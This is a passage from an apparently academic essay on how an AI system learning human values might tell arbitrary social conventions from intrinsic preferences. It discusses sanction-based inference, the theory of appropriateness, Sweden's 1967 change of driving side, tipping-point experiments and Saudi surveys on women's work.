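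Vinitsky and colleagues note that some norms help a group simply because they are public knowledge, so people know which of several equilibria to expect. Conventions work this way, with little or no punishment. A system that learned only from sanctions would miss many of the conventions it needed to follow. It would also have to learn from what people do or from what happens to those who fail to match others' behavior. Hadfield's advice to watch punishment doesn't exclude this.

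### Other reasons for punishing

An observer who sees a punishment still has to work out what it was for. Agents in the berry field also zap one another when they compete for the same berry, and adding the classifier left the total number of zaps about the same. Drivers honk to warn as well as to scold. Bystanders' reactions are better evidence of what a group requires than victims' complaints, because almost anyone will object to being hurt. Hadfield and her colleagues focus on punishment by third parties, which they regard as distinctively human.

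Even a bystander's disapproval may not express a rule. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, people tend to feel good and act friendlier when they see familiar behavior, and to feel bad and act less friendly when they see unfamiliar behavior. On this account, much early enforcement requires no concept of a norm. If a foreigner bows in an office where everyone shakes hands, people there may be less friendly to him only because bowing is unfamiliar to them.

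*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that metanorms, the informal rules about enforcement, also vary substantially between societies. A learner that expects shouting might miss a raised eyebrow that everyone else in the room understands as punishment.

People can even punish others for breaking a rule that they themselves privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, asked 52 students to taste three wines, A, B and C, in groups of six. All three came from the same bottle, but C had vinegar added. Each student saw ratings from four other tasters, who were simulated by computer. The four praised A and ranked B, the identical wine, below C. After the student's turn, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the rest by rating A and B the same.

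The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 had followed the group in rating B below A. These 27 graded the dissenter below the four who had agreed with one another when the grades were public, but above them when the grades were anonymous. Students who had not followed the group preferred the dissenter either way.

Some of the 27 may have honestly thought that B tasted worse, since eleven other students rated it above A even though the samples were identical. But that would not explain why the grades changed when others could see them. Willer and colleagues conclude that people who have gone along with a group punish dissenters to show that their own agreement was sincere.

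They repeated the design with 76 students, using a passage from a hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. They attributed the passage to a Harvard philosopher. On a scale where an A is worth 4, students gave it 1.56 when rating it privately and 2.73 when rating it publicly after four simulated readers had praised it. Those who praised it tended to mark the lone critic down in public, but in private they gave the critic about the same grades as everyone else.

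A low grade from a stranger is a mild sanction, and the researchers had deliberately made the students anxious about looking unsophisticated. The effect also did not appear in a pilot with 18 students, where the simulated tasters praised the wine containing vinegar and the students refused to go along. People may need some doubt about their own judgment before they will enforce a view they don't hold.

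In a third study, Willer and colleagues found that enforcing a norm makes a person look like a genuine believer. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that audiences are often alert to the possibility that an enforcer has something to hide. Both findings are reasons for a system not to treat enforcement as proof of conviction. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes a fully intrinsic norm as one that a person wants to follow and wants others to follow as an end in itself. The wine tasters penalized others for dissenting without having any such wish.

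A system that learned from the tasters' public grades would correctly infer that the group required members to rank A above B, but it would be mistaken if it also concluded that the members thought A was better. If the members also misjudged one another's opinions, the requirement could last a long time with hardly anyone in favor of it.

### What sanctions separate

Sanctions are good evidence of whether a practice is a norm or a habit. Suppose witnesses object to 30 percent of breaches of a norm, but to only 2 percent of departures from a mere habit, out of surprise or personal taste. If a learner sees 20 people depart from the usual practice and nobody objects, the evidence favors a habit by about 840 to 1. If witnesses object to six of the 20, it favors a norm by about 100,000 to 1. The method requires people who break the pattern in front of others and a rough idea of how often people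 object to things that are merely odd.

Sanctions don't separate a convention from a value, because groups enforce both and leave examples of both unenforced:

| Practice | Do others punish a breach? | Would another practice have served as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter | No | No |
| Using the office's usual file format | Rarely | Yes |
| Keeping right on American roads | Yes | Yes |
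| Using dark feathers on Awá arrows | Yes | Yes, for hunting |
| Not stealing | Yes | No |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that a system that doesn't distinguish important rules from silly ones would treat every rule it saw people enforce as equally important to human values. They expect important rules to differ between places only for a reason, while silly rules may differ for any reason or none. A system could therefore use variation between groups to tell which rules people care about.

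The rule about which side of the road to drive on doesn't fit this scheme. Keeping right is an important rule by the scheme's definition, since each driver's compliance protects the others. But people in Britain drive on the left, and drivers in either place would be no worse off with the other's rule. Strict enforcement shows how much drivers value their lives, and it would be just as strict if a country that drives on the right had settled on the left.

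## The view that preferences are themselves made by convention

Modeling the whole game, giving norms their own variable and watching sanctions are all ways to separate people's preferences from their group's conventions. Some researchers doubt that preferences exist independently of conventions. They think both come from what people have seen others do and approve of.

The fullest version of this view comes from a team based mainly at Google DeepMind, which includes Raphael Köster, the first author of the berry-field simulation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue against the idea that people maximize rewards. If the theory is right, an IRL system that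 watches American drivers is looking for a reward function that played no part in producing their driving.

### Acting by completing a pattern

Leibo and colleagues model a person as an actor with a language model in the brain. The person perceives a situation, relevant memories come to mind, and the language model fills in what the person does next, much as it would the next word of a text. They call this predictive pattern completion.

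In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and the network completes the scene with Alice eating the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering a rule against eating apples would affect her more strongly and in many more situations. If the table held an apple and a plate, she would not need a memory to stop her from eating the plate, because the network already contains that kind of common sense.

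According to Leibo and colleagues, people in social situations act as if they first worked out what kind of situation they were in and what kind of person they were, and then did what such a person does there. This process doesn't involve scoring the options. Leibo and colleagues don't claim that people literally go through these steps in their heads.

People form preferences by working out what kind of person they are. Nobody is born preferring electronic dance music to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music. Someone who has many memories of happily listening to folk music concludes that they are the kind of person who likes it, which influences what they listen to next. With enough repetition, the pattern passes from memory into the network, and the person can act on it without recalling anything. Leibo and colleagues extend this to morality by quoting the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who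 thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way around.

They also define convention more broadly than Lewis did. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they count any pattern as a convention if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent, whatever they prefer or expect. The 2026 paper turns this into a hypothetical test in which someone replaces a fraction *f* of the cars a driver remembers on the right with cars on the left. If a larger *f* makes her more likely to keep left, she is sensitive to convention. A taste for folk music can be conventional in the same way, since different memories would have produced a different taste.

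### The argument from parsimony

Leibo and colleagues think that reward-based theories and their own approach are both general enough to account for all the facts, but that theirs is simpler.

The 2026 paper begins by showing that pattern completion can do whatever a reward-maximizing agent can. If a text states the goal of a game, describes the current position and asks what the player does next, a powerful enough network will answer with the move that best serves the goal. Choosing by expected value then becomes one practice among many. According to the paper, people learn it in fields such as economics and engineering, where colleagues penalize those who ignore it.

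If the two theories explain the same facts, we should prefer the one with fewer parts. Both need something like a language model to represent common sense, but a reward-based theory also needs a reward function, which the modeler has to supply and often gets wrong. Leibo and colleagues compare reward functions to the epicycles Ptolemy added to make his astronomy fit the planets. They also argue that a theory that starts from preferences needs an additional mechanism to explain where they come from, while pattern completion explains tastes and actions by the same process.

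IRL and revealed preference, the economists' method of inferring preferences from choices, avoid part of this criticism because nobody has to write down the reward in advance. But Leibo and colleagues object that both assume a fixed reward function. Someone who chooses rock music at one time and electronic music later violates that assumption just by changing their mind.

This objection is strong against the simplest kind of IRL. A more flexible method could let the reward depend on what the person has heard before, but it would have to estimate more unknowns from the same record. The parsimony argument is harder to judge. A theory without a reward function still needs an enormous network to store all its information about people, and "drivers want to avoid collisions" is a much shorter explanation of traffic. Leibo and colleagues would answer that a theory with a reward function needs the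 network too.

They also write that they don't regard their theory as describing what people are really like, because they think a theory should be judged only by its usefulness. So their claim that there are no underlying preferences means only that a model of human behavior doesn't need to include them.

### A vegetarian, explained both ways

Suppose Mira grew up in a family that ate no meat. On the pattern-completion account, years of meals and encouragement have taught her that she is a vegetarian, and she orders what a vegetarian orders. Leibo and colleagues use a similar case and note that news of a sale on meat would not normally affect such a person.

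On a preference-based account, Mira dislikes meat. If her dislike is worth 5 units, the choice rule used for the drivers gives her a 0.7 percent chance of ordering meat. A sale that makes meat worth 1 unit more raises the chance to 1.8 percent. The theories make different predictions here, but few people's meal records would be long enough to show the difference.

A move gives a clearer contrast. Suppose Mira goes to live in a town where everyone eats meat, and returns home ten years later.

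| Explanation of her diet | First month away | Tenth year away | First month back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic preference against meat | No meat | No meat | No meat |
| Conditional preference for eating as others do | Meat | Meat | No meat |
| Preference formed by precedent | Mostly no meat | Probably meat | Probably still meat |

If precedent forms Mira's preferences, they should change slowly in both directions, because new memories have to outweigh old ones. But Leibo and colleagues don't specify how the network learns from experience, so the theory doesn't predict how long this takes. A preference theorist can also reproduce the bottom row by assuming that Mira's liking for meat grows each time she eats it.

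A preference theorist can reproduce any row exactly by setting the reward for each dish to the natural logarithm of its chance. If the network gives the vegetable dish a 90 percent chance and the meat dish 10 percent, the rewards are −0.11 for the vegetables and −2.30 for the meat. With β set to 1, the choice rule turns these rewards back into 90 and 10 percent. The same method works in every situation, so no behavior can be evidence against one theory but not the other unless someone limits what the rewards or the network may depend on. Leibo and colleagues accept that their theory can be translated into rewards, but consider the translation a complicated answer to a simple question.

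The one-person model's estimate of 4.6 for American drivers is a number of this kind. It summarizes one town's traffic and would not apply to the same drivers on a ranch or in Britain. One can accept this warning about learned rewards without accepting the rest of the theory.

### Needs, resentment and reform

Hunger and pain are an obvious difficulty for this view, since people don't need a society to dislike being burned. Leibo and colleagues allow for influences that don't come from other people, such as the heat of a fire or the pain of picking up a hot coal. They think individual trial and error explains little of what people do, partly because people can learn about fire from others without touching it.

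This reply brings something much like a reward back into the theory. Leibo and colleagues anticipate a similar complaint about words such as "encourage", and answer that incentives do affect people but that a model can describe the effect without a numerical score. They also concede that their theory suggests no immediate role for dopamine, a brain chemical that many neuroscientists link to reward. The theory also takes hunger as given, since Alice's hunger is one of the things she remembers. A wish not to be burned would remain no matter what other people did, so it is an intrinsic preference even if we call it something else.

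People also resent customs they follow, as with the women in Bicchieri's example who wear the veil but dislike it. The theory can accommodate this because it allows influences to conflict within one person. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whiskey club that favors smoky varieties. They argue that these influences share no common scale, so no single reward function can combine them, and that the context determines which one guides the person. A defender could similarly argue that a woman might wear the veil because of what she has learned about dressing in public, and complain about it because of what she has learned from friends or because it is uncomfortable.

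That explains how she can resent the veil, but it gives an observer no reason to trust her complaint over her compliance. Asking her for reasons may not help, because Leibo and colleagues treat explaining an action as a separate task from doing it. They cite a study of Jain worshippers in India who place a flower on an idol. Some said they did it to become pure like a flower, some said the scent made worship more pleasant, and others said it meant nothing and was just what Jains do.

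Reformers reject a custom that most people around them accept. Leibo and colleagues write that appropriateness is not inherently conservative and that calls for reform often appeal to identity. The 2024 paper adds that the network can combine influences into behavior that none of them suggested alone. A lone reformer adds too little precedent to change a convention, but a group can add enough. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, a minority with a different convention won over everyone else once it passed about 25 percent of the group. Both supporters and critics of the theory could accept this result, since it is evidence about how a reform spreads more than about why anyone wanted it.

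The hardest question is whether a theory without preferences can call a convention bad for the people who follow it. Lewis's friends, who keep meeting at the worst of three places, each get a payoff of 1 when they could get 1.5. That comparison relies on payoffs, which Leibo and colleagues have removed from their theory. They do write that norms can be unfair or inefficient, and that some cause material harm. They also treat norms as technologies for living together, which can work well or badly. By these standards, a food rule that spreads disease would count as bad, but the friends suffer no material harm.

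A defender could go further than Leibo and colleagues do and reply that the friends have learned elsewhere what makes a good meeting place and can see that theirs doesn't meet that standard. This reply works as long as some of what people have learned conflicts with the convention. If all of a group's customs supported one another, its members would have no standard by which to object to any of them, and neither would a system that had learned everything from those members.

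### Conventions that people come to value

A milder claim is that people have preferences but that living in a society changes them. Researchers call this internalization. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) defines it in evolutionary terms, as a tendency to follow the majority even when this lowers one's own fitness. Economic models usually include it in the reward function. In *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior* (2024), each person has a value *v* for how much they care about a norm, from 0 for someone who considers only their own payoff to 1 for someone who only follows the norm.

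In the earlier example, a bow is worth 4 to the employee at work and −1 in an office where nobody understands it as respect. If after twenty years she came to value bowing for its own sake at 2, a bow would be worth 6 in her old office and 1 in the new one, so she would keep bowing even in the new office. An arbitrary convention would have become an intrinsic preference. A one-person model that inferred she likes bowing would then be right, but it would still overstate how much she likes it.

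Marriage rules suggest how deeply convention can shape preferences. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) reports that parts of Korea absolutely forbid marriage between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits it. In parts of south India, people consider it wrong to marry the child of a parent's same-sex sibling but not the child of an opposite-sex sibling. People treat these rules as moral even though they differ from place to place.

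Some of the best experimental evidence on internalization comes from Peysakhovich and Rand's *Habits of Virtue* (2016), in which 96 people played the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners in one of two settings. In the cooperative setting, a pair played another round with probability 7/8, and a player who defected on a cooperator gained 1. If the partner then stopped cooperating, the defector lost 3 in every later round, or 21 on average. In the other setting, the probability of another round was 1/8, defecting gained 2, and the expected later loss was only about 0.4. Cooperation could therefore last only in the first setting.

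After about 50 rounds, everyone played one-time anonymous games. People from the cooperative setting were more generous, even in the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give to someone who can do nothing in return. Expectations about the other player's response therefore cannot explain the difference. Earnings cannot explain it either, because Peysakhovich and Rand gave the other group more money at the start. In a second experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting were also more likely to pay to punish selfishness toward a third person.

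The first experiment had only six sessions, and everyone in a session had the same setting, so its results are less precise than its 96 participants might suggest. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were much less affected by the setting. If the games had given people a new intrinsic preference, it should have survived reflection, so part of the change was probably habit. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* describes a related study in which people came to the laboratory twice to share money with anonymous strangers. This experience reduced their intuitive cooperation, and the researchers suggest that cooperation may be a reversible habit.

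An arbitrary starting point can also have lasting effects. In *Altruism begets altruism*, Heger used a default option to get more people to give in the first round of an experiment. Among those who gave because of the default, the propensity to give in the second round rose by 40 percentage points, or 200 percent. But an experiment in *The Effects of Nudges* found only a small trend of this kind from one day to the next. *The more the better?* predicts a pull in the opposite direction, because people who feel good about one good deed may feel free to do less afterwards.

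Seeing what others do can affect behavior more than seeing what they approve of. In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, people chose generous actions 10.7 percent less often after seeing frequent selfish actions, but only 2.8 percent less often after seeing lenient judgments of selfishness. Generous examples and strict judgments raised the rate of generous choices by similar amounts, 6.5 and 5.4 percent. This partly supports Mackie's view that practice comes before approval, though a change in behavior soon after exposure could also be conformity.

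Evidence of internalization also comes from outside the laboratory. U.S. states legalized same-sex marriage at different times, and Leibo and colleagues cite a study that used the staggered dates to show that legalization itself changed people's attitudes. Other evidence suggests that people adapt to wherever they are. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes research on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, whose camps kept differing in how much members contributed to a common pool, even though people often moved between camps. If people had carried a fixed level of generosity from camp to camp, the camps should have become more alike. Their behavior looks more like a conditional preference for giving what others in the camp give.

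## Which observations can tell a convention from a preference

The Hadza evidence depends on people changing camps. An observer can tell a convention from an intrinsic preference only when other people's behavior or expectations change while a person's other circumstances stay the same. Someone following a convention will then change their behavior too, while someone acting on an intrinsic preference will not.

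Researchers with different views would use different observations to tell a convention from a preference. Those who model the whole game need variation in what other people do. Those who separate norms from desires want to see how people act where the rule doesn't apply. Hadfield would watch the response when someone breaks the pattern. If Leibo and colleagues are right, no observation will uncover a fixed preference, and we can learn at most how quickly people adapt to new precedents.

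### Groups with different customs

Similar people in different places may well do different things if a practice is a convention, but they should do the same thing if it comes from an intrinsic preference. It is hard to find people who are similar enough for this comparison. Comparing the two towns in the driving example settled the question only because the system assumed that drivers in both had the same payoffs. People wear coats less often in Miami than in Pittsburgh because of the weather, so the difference doesn't show that wearing coats is a convention.

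Agreement between groups can also mislead, because groups adjust to one another. Baldwin, a U.S. highway official, reports in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* that every country on the European mainland drove on the right once Sweden had switched in 1967. But Sweden switched largely to match its neighbors, so its choice adds almost no evidence that Europeans prefer the right. An observer who treated each country as separate evidence might mistake the convention for a preference.

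Observing the same people in different groups removes much of the doubt about whether differences in behavior come from differences in taste. Before Sweden switched to driving on the right, its neighbors on land already did, and 1.5 million vehicles crossed its border in 1955. A Swede who drove on the left at home and on the right in Norway can't have cared more about driving on the left than about matching other drivers.

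The same driver could still have liked the left a little. Suppose that matching is worth 6 to her and being on the left is worth 1.28, in the units of the driving equation, and that 99 percent of other drivers follow the local rule in each country. Keeping right abroad has an advantage of 0.98 × 6 − 1.28 = 4.6, so she is on the wrong side 1 percent of the time. Keeping left at home has an advantage of 0.98 × 6 + 1.28 = 7.16, so she is on the wrong side 0.08 percent of the time. Her preference shows only in her mistakes, which are about 13 times as common abroad. Unfamiliarity would produce the same imbalance in a driver with no preference. Baldwin reports that accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad, and foreign vehicles in Sweden, were rising faster than the number of border crossings. The authorities blamed the difference in traffic rules, and such accidents would be poor evidence that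 drivers preferred one side of the road.

### Sweden changes sides

When a group changes its convention, the same people all face a new pattern of behavior at once. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament nevertheless voted almost 6 to 1 in May 1963 to move to the right, and the country switched at 5 a.m. on September 3, 1967. Traffic stopped for only five hours in most of the country and for 28 hours in Stockholm.

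Drivers changed sides at once, as they would if they had been following a convention. The one-person model, in which drivers like the left for its own sake, would have predicted a drift back. But the speed of the change shows only that drivers cared more about avoiding collisions and fines than about driving on the left. Even a driver with a strong preference for the left would have switched to avoid oncoming traffic.

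Old habits lasted longer. In a survey for the commission that ran the switch, the average driver reported at least one relapse into driving on the left. Nearly two months after the switch, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before it. An AI system observing these slips might mistake them for a lingering preference for the left. Slips that come from habit should fade with practice and happen mostly when people aren't paying attention, whereas a driver who preferred the left would choose it deliberately on an empty road.

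A voter could oppose the change simply because it was expensive, so the referendum is weaker evidence that Swedes preferred the left than it seems. Baldwin puts the cost at about $120 million in a country with 2 million motor vehicles, or $60 per vehicle. Suppose a voter doesn't care which side she drives on, expects to pay $60, and thinks sharing a rule with the neighboring countries will be worth $2 a year to her for 20 years. The change would leave her $20 worse off, so she votes to keep the left. Another voter expects to pay nothing and gets the same $2 a year from a shared rule, but he values driving on the left at $5 a year. He votes the same way because the change would leave him $3 a year worse off.

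Once the change is over, the first voter has already paid for it, gains $2 a year from the new rule and has no reason to go back. The second voter still loses $3 a year and wants the old rule back. Nearly two months after the switch, a public opinion poll found 57 percent of Swedes in favor of the change and 20 percent against. If most of the 83 percent had been like the second voter, the opposition should have been much larger.

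The comparison is imperfect because the poll came twelve years after the vote and asked a different question, and only about half the electorate had voted in 1955. Baldwin suggests that people may just have been accepting the inevitable. Leibo and colleagues could add that people approve of what they already do, so Swedes may have come to like driving on the right by doing it. A poll in the last week of August 1967 would have helped. By then the country had spent most of the money, but hardly anyone had driven on the right at home, so support could not have come from practice.

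The two sides may not have been equally good for Sweden either. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so in left-hand traffic the driver sat next to the curb and had a poor view of the road ahead when overtaking. Popular Science reports that Rösel, a researcher, found fewer accidents after the switch and credited the change of side rather than the lower speed limits or other safety measures that came with it. If he is right, Swedes were like Lewis's friends who keep meeting at the worst of three places, and a large majority voted in the referendum for an arrangement that served them less well.

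### Conventions made in a laboratory

Historical changes are rare, and many other things change with them. In an experiment, researchers can change other people's behavior and keep everything else the same. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs. Both people in a pair saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and they didn't know how large the group was.

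Every group soon settled on a single name, and nobody had a reason to prefer it except that the others used it. The researchers then added confederates, people working for them who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 percent of the members, and by the end an average of only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent confederates, most of the others switched. In one matched pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

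Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model. Each player remembers about the last 12 partners and uses whichever name was more common among them. Suppose a player chooses at random when the two names are tied. If 21 percent of the group always use the new name, only about 2 percent of the others happen to meet enough partners using it to switch, and the number of converts stops growing there. If the minority is 25 percent, about 3 percent switch at first. Their partners then meet the new name slightly more often, so a few more people switch, and this continues until nearly everyone has. The outcome changes at a minority of about 24 percent, close to the 24.3 percent they calculate for large populations.

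An intrinsic preference predicts no change in either case, while a convention predicts almost no change below a threshold and a very large change above it. A test that disturbs a group only slightly can therefore mistake a convention for a preference. Someone who watched a group resist a 21 percent minority would see 94 percent of its members keep a name they had no reason to like. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes a similar point about norms outside the laboratory. Even when people share reasons to drop a norm, it can last because those who move first are often worse off for it.

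The size of the minority that a group can resist doesn't measure how much its members like the old name. When Centola and colleagues gave simulated players a bias toward the established convention, only slightly larger minorities were enough to overturn it. They also stress that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. Their experiment left out the emotional ties that people outside the laboratory have to what they do. *Evolution of language*, a study of eBay data, warns that results from small laboratory groups are hard to generalize. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* describes an earlier experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, which showed that changes in who interacts with whom can be enough to spread a convention through a whole population without any institution to guide it. An observer who doesn't know the network may therefore misjudge how strong a push the test needs.

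Changing one person's partner is a smaller intervention. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had pairs of people play a color-matching game that other researchers had given to captive baboons. Pairs settled on arbitrary rankings of the colors, which determined their choice between any two. Such a ranking looks like a preference to an economist, since someone who ranks red above blue and blue above green will choose consistently. Mohan and Biro then paired experienced players with newcomers. The new pairs formed conventions faster, but they didn't reproduce the experienced player's ranking. If the ranking had reflected a taste in colors, the experienced players would have had some reason to keep it with a new partner.

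The same experiment shows why behavior that continues without any need to coordinate is weak evidence of a preference. Some pairs could see each other's screens and could perhaps have matched more simply by looking, yet they kept to their rankings. Habit may explain this, as it did for the Swedish pedestrians. People who keep up a practice alone may like it, do it out of habit, or have come to accept it as a rule. If they drop it as soon as nobody else is involved, an observer can be fairly confident that they didn't value it for its own sake. That doesn't show the practice was a convention, though, since fear of disapproval has the same effect. The wine tasters who graded a dissenter down in public and up in private, for example, were responding to a norm.

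### Asking people

Questions can cover situations that have never occurred, but they can tell a convention from a preference only if they state what other people do. An American asked which side of the road she prefers to drive on will probably say the right, but she will be assuming that everyone else drives there too.

Based on Bicchieri's definitions, a researcher could ask an employee who bows whether she thinks her colleagues bow, whether she thinks they expect her to, and whether she would still bow if neither were true. If she would stop as soon as the others stopped, her preference depends on what they do, as in a convention. If she would stop only when they no longer expected her to bow, she is responding to a norm. If she would continue in every case, the preference may be intrinsic. Asking what she would do in an office where a nod shows the same respect would also help show whether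 she cares about the bow itself or about the respect.

People can answer such questions wrongly without lying, as Bicchieri's habitually truthful person or a member of Burge's isolated society might. They may also give the answer that makes them look better, since "I would do it anyway" sounds more principled than "I do it because everyone does".

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, pay people to guess how others will judge an action, such as keeping all the money in a dictator game. Suppose a rater sees no harm in keeping it all but expects 80 percent of other raters to call it inappropriate, and she earns $5 if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen rater. She would earn $4 on average by calling it inappropriate and $1 by giving her own opinion, so the payment encourages her to report what she believes the group thinks. Because each rater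 is trying to match the others, the method relies on the same mutual expectations that keep drivers on one side of the road.

Krupka and Weber found that concern for these norms, combined with concern for money, predicted how sharing changed across several versions of the game, while most existing theories of social preferences did not account for the changes. The relative weight people gave to norms and money was fairly constant across experiments. This is useful for a system trying to infer values, because it suggests that people can share more in one version than in another without becoming more generous, if they think others consider different actions appropriate. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that the norms people described did not depend on whether they gave money, received it or had no stake.

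*When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, whose norms differ between countries. People born in the United States and people born elsewhere tried to match their ratings with those of another participant, who was either from the same university or born in the same country. A researcher can then see whether the same person gives different ratings for different groups. A student who rates lateness more harshly when matching with classmates than when matching with people from her own country is describing each group's standards, and neither rating has to match her own opinion.

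The method has two weaknesses as a test for conventions. Shared disapproval, like sanctions, can't show whether another rule would have worked equally well. Also, because participants are paid for matching answers rather than correct ones, a group whose members all misjudge one another will agree on the wrong answer.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

Pluralistic ignorance would not show up in a log of behavior or sanctions, as in Bicchieri's example of women who each think they are alone in disliking the veil. Asking people privately what they think, and what they believe others think, can reveal it. Telling them what others actually think then shows whether the mistake was affecting their behavior.

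In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) report a national online survey of about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. Only 4 percent had a wife who worked outside the home, but 82 percent agreed that women should be allowed to do so, and 92 percent underestimated how many of the others agreed. An observer who knew only the first figure would wrongly conclude that Saudi men oppose women working outside the home.

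Some men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers let half of the sample hide their answers. These men saw a list of policies and reported only how many they supported. For some of them, the list also included women working outside the home. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who support it, without any man revealing his own position. That share was 80 percent, almost the same as when men answered openly.

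The main experiment took place in October 2017 with 500 married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 people from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63 percent of the others in their session agreed, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men how many people in their session had agreed. Finally, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

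Of the men who weren't told their neighbors' opinions, 23.5 percent chose the job service, compared with 32.0 percent of those who were. If men had chosen only by their own opinions of women working, learning their neighbors' opinions should have made no difference. Among the 374 men who had guessed too low or exactly right, the rate rose from 21.4 to 33.5 percent. Among the 126 who had guessed too high, it fell from 30.9 to 28.2 percent, which could easily be chance. This pattern would be expected if men were responding to what they believed others thought, although the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

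The information might instead have changed men's own opinions, which the researchers didn't ask about again afterward. But the effect was about the same size among men who already supported women's work and didn't need persuading. Most men who received the information still took the gift card, but they didn't necessarily oppose women's work. Their wives may not have wanted a job or may already have had one. About 65 percent of the men said their wives were employed, mostly from home.

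Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone. According to their husbands, 16.2 percent of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8 percent in the other group. The shares who had gone to an interview were 5.8 percent and 1.1 percent. In the informed group, 9.4 percent of wives worked outside the home, compared with 7.4 percent in the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The husbands knew which survey they had taken part in, so some may have exaggerated.

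In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company recruited about 300 women who had expressed interest in interviewing people by phone from home. It offered them a choice between that job and interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. Telling some of the women about the 82 percent result from the national survey raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to 33 percent and, according to company records, the share who turned up to work there from 15 to 26 percent.

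Pluralistic ignorance only loosely describes the Riyadh men, who underestimated support but still guessed, on average, that a majority (63 percent) was in favor. The term better describes their beliefs about neighbors in general. In the follow-up calls, men who had not received the information guessed that 44 percent of people in their neighborhood supported women working outside the home, while the informed men guessed 57 percent. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found a similar underestimate among male and female students at King Saud University, but markedly different patterns for questions about how a mother's work affects her family. People who are mistaken about one part of a custom may therefore not be mistaken about the rest.

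### What a system can learn by watching

An AI system could get some of this evidence by passive observation. Travel records show the same people in countries with different rules, and ordinary logs show what happens when a law or a software default changes. But a system that learns only by watching has to wait for such events, and many customs last for generations without one. Records of what people do alone are harder to collect without invading their privacy. The system may also find answers to questions other people have asked, as in the Swedish poll, but it can't choose the questions.

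The conditional questions, paid matching games and private surveys all require the system or its operators to ask people. Changing a partner's behavior or telling people what their neighbors think is an intervention, which can change the group as well as measure it. The Riyadh men's beliefs were still different months later, and Centola and colleagues' confederates overturned the conventions they were testing. Centola and colleagues point out that organizations and governments can also use confederates online to shift what people do and believe.

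| Observation | If it is a convention | If it is an intrinsic preference | When it misleads | How a system could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar groups elsewhere | Customs may differ | Same behavior | Tastes or circumstances differ, or groups copied each other | Watching |
| Same people in a new group | They switch | They carry on | Habits persist, and matching can hide a mild taste | Watching, if people move |
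| Whole group changes its custom | Quick change, little wish to go back | Lasting wish to go back | Cost of switching looks like love of the old way | Watching, if a change occurs |
| Some others change their behavior | Little effect, then a sudden shift | No effect | The minority is too small | Intervention, or a lucky accident |
| Behavior when alone | It stops | It continues | Habit keeps it going, or fear of disapproval was the cause | Watching, at a cost to privacy |
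| "Would you do it if others didn't?" | No | Yes | People don't know or want to look principled | Asking |
| Payment for matching others' ratings | Disapproval of breaches, if it has become a norm | Little shared disapproval | Groups also disapprove of breaches of real values | Asking |
| Correcting beliefs about others | Behavior changes | No change | The information changes people's own opinions | Asking, then intervention |

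## Whether people and language models can tell them apart

Most people learn their neighbors' customs without testing them, by watching what others do, seeing an occasional rebuke, and sometimes hearing what one ought to do. Psychologists have studied what children and adults conclude from such evidence, and AI researchers have recently given language models similar tasks.

### Children who infer a rule from one action

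Infants connect fitting in with approval before they can talk. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen in surprise. The infants were surprised when a group rejected someone who behaved as the group did, and when it welcomed someone who behaved differently.

Three-year-olds can infer a rule from a single action. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with children in Germany. In the first, 48 children watched an adult take an object and a tool out of her bag, laugh as if surprised, and do something arbitrary, such as pushing the object forward with the long side of the tool. A puppet then moved the object in another way, with much the same result. For some children, the adult made eye contact and said "Look!" Others happened to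 see a stranger do it at the next table, either on purpose or by accident. The second experiment used junk from a trash bag, such as a damaged snail shell, so that the objects would not suggest a proper use.

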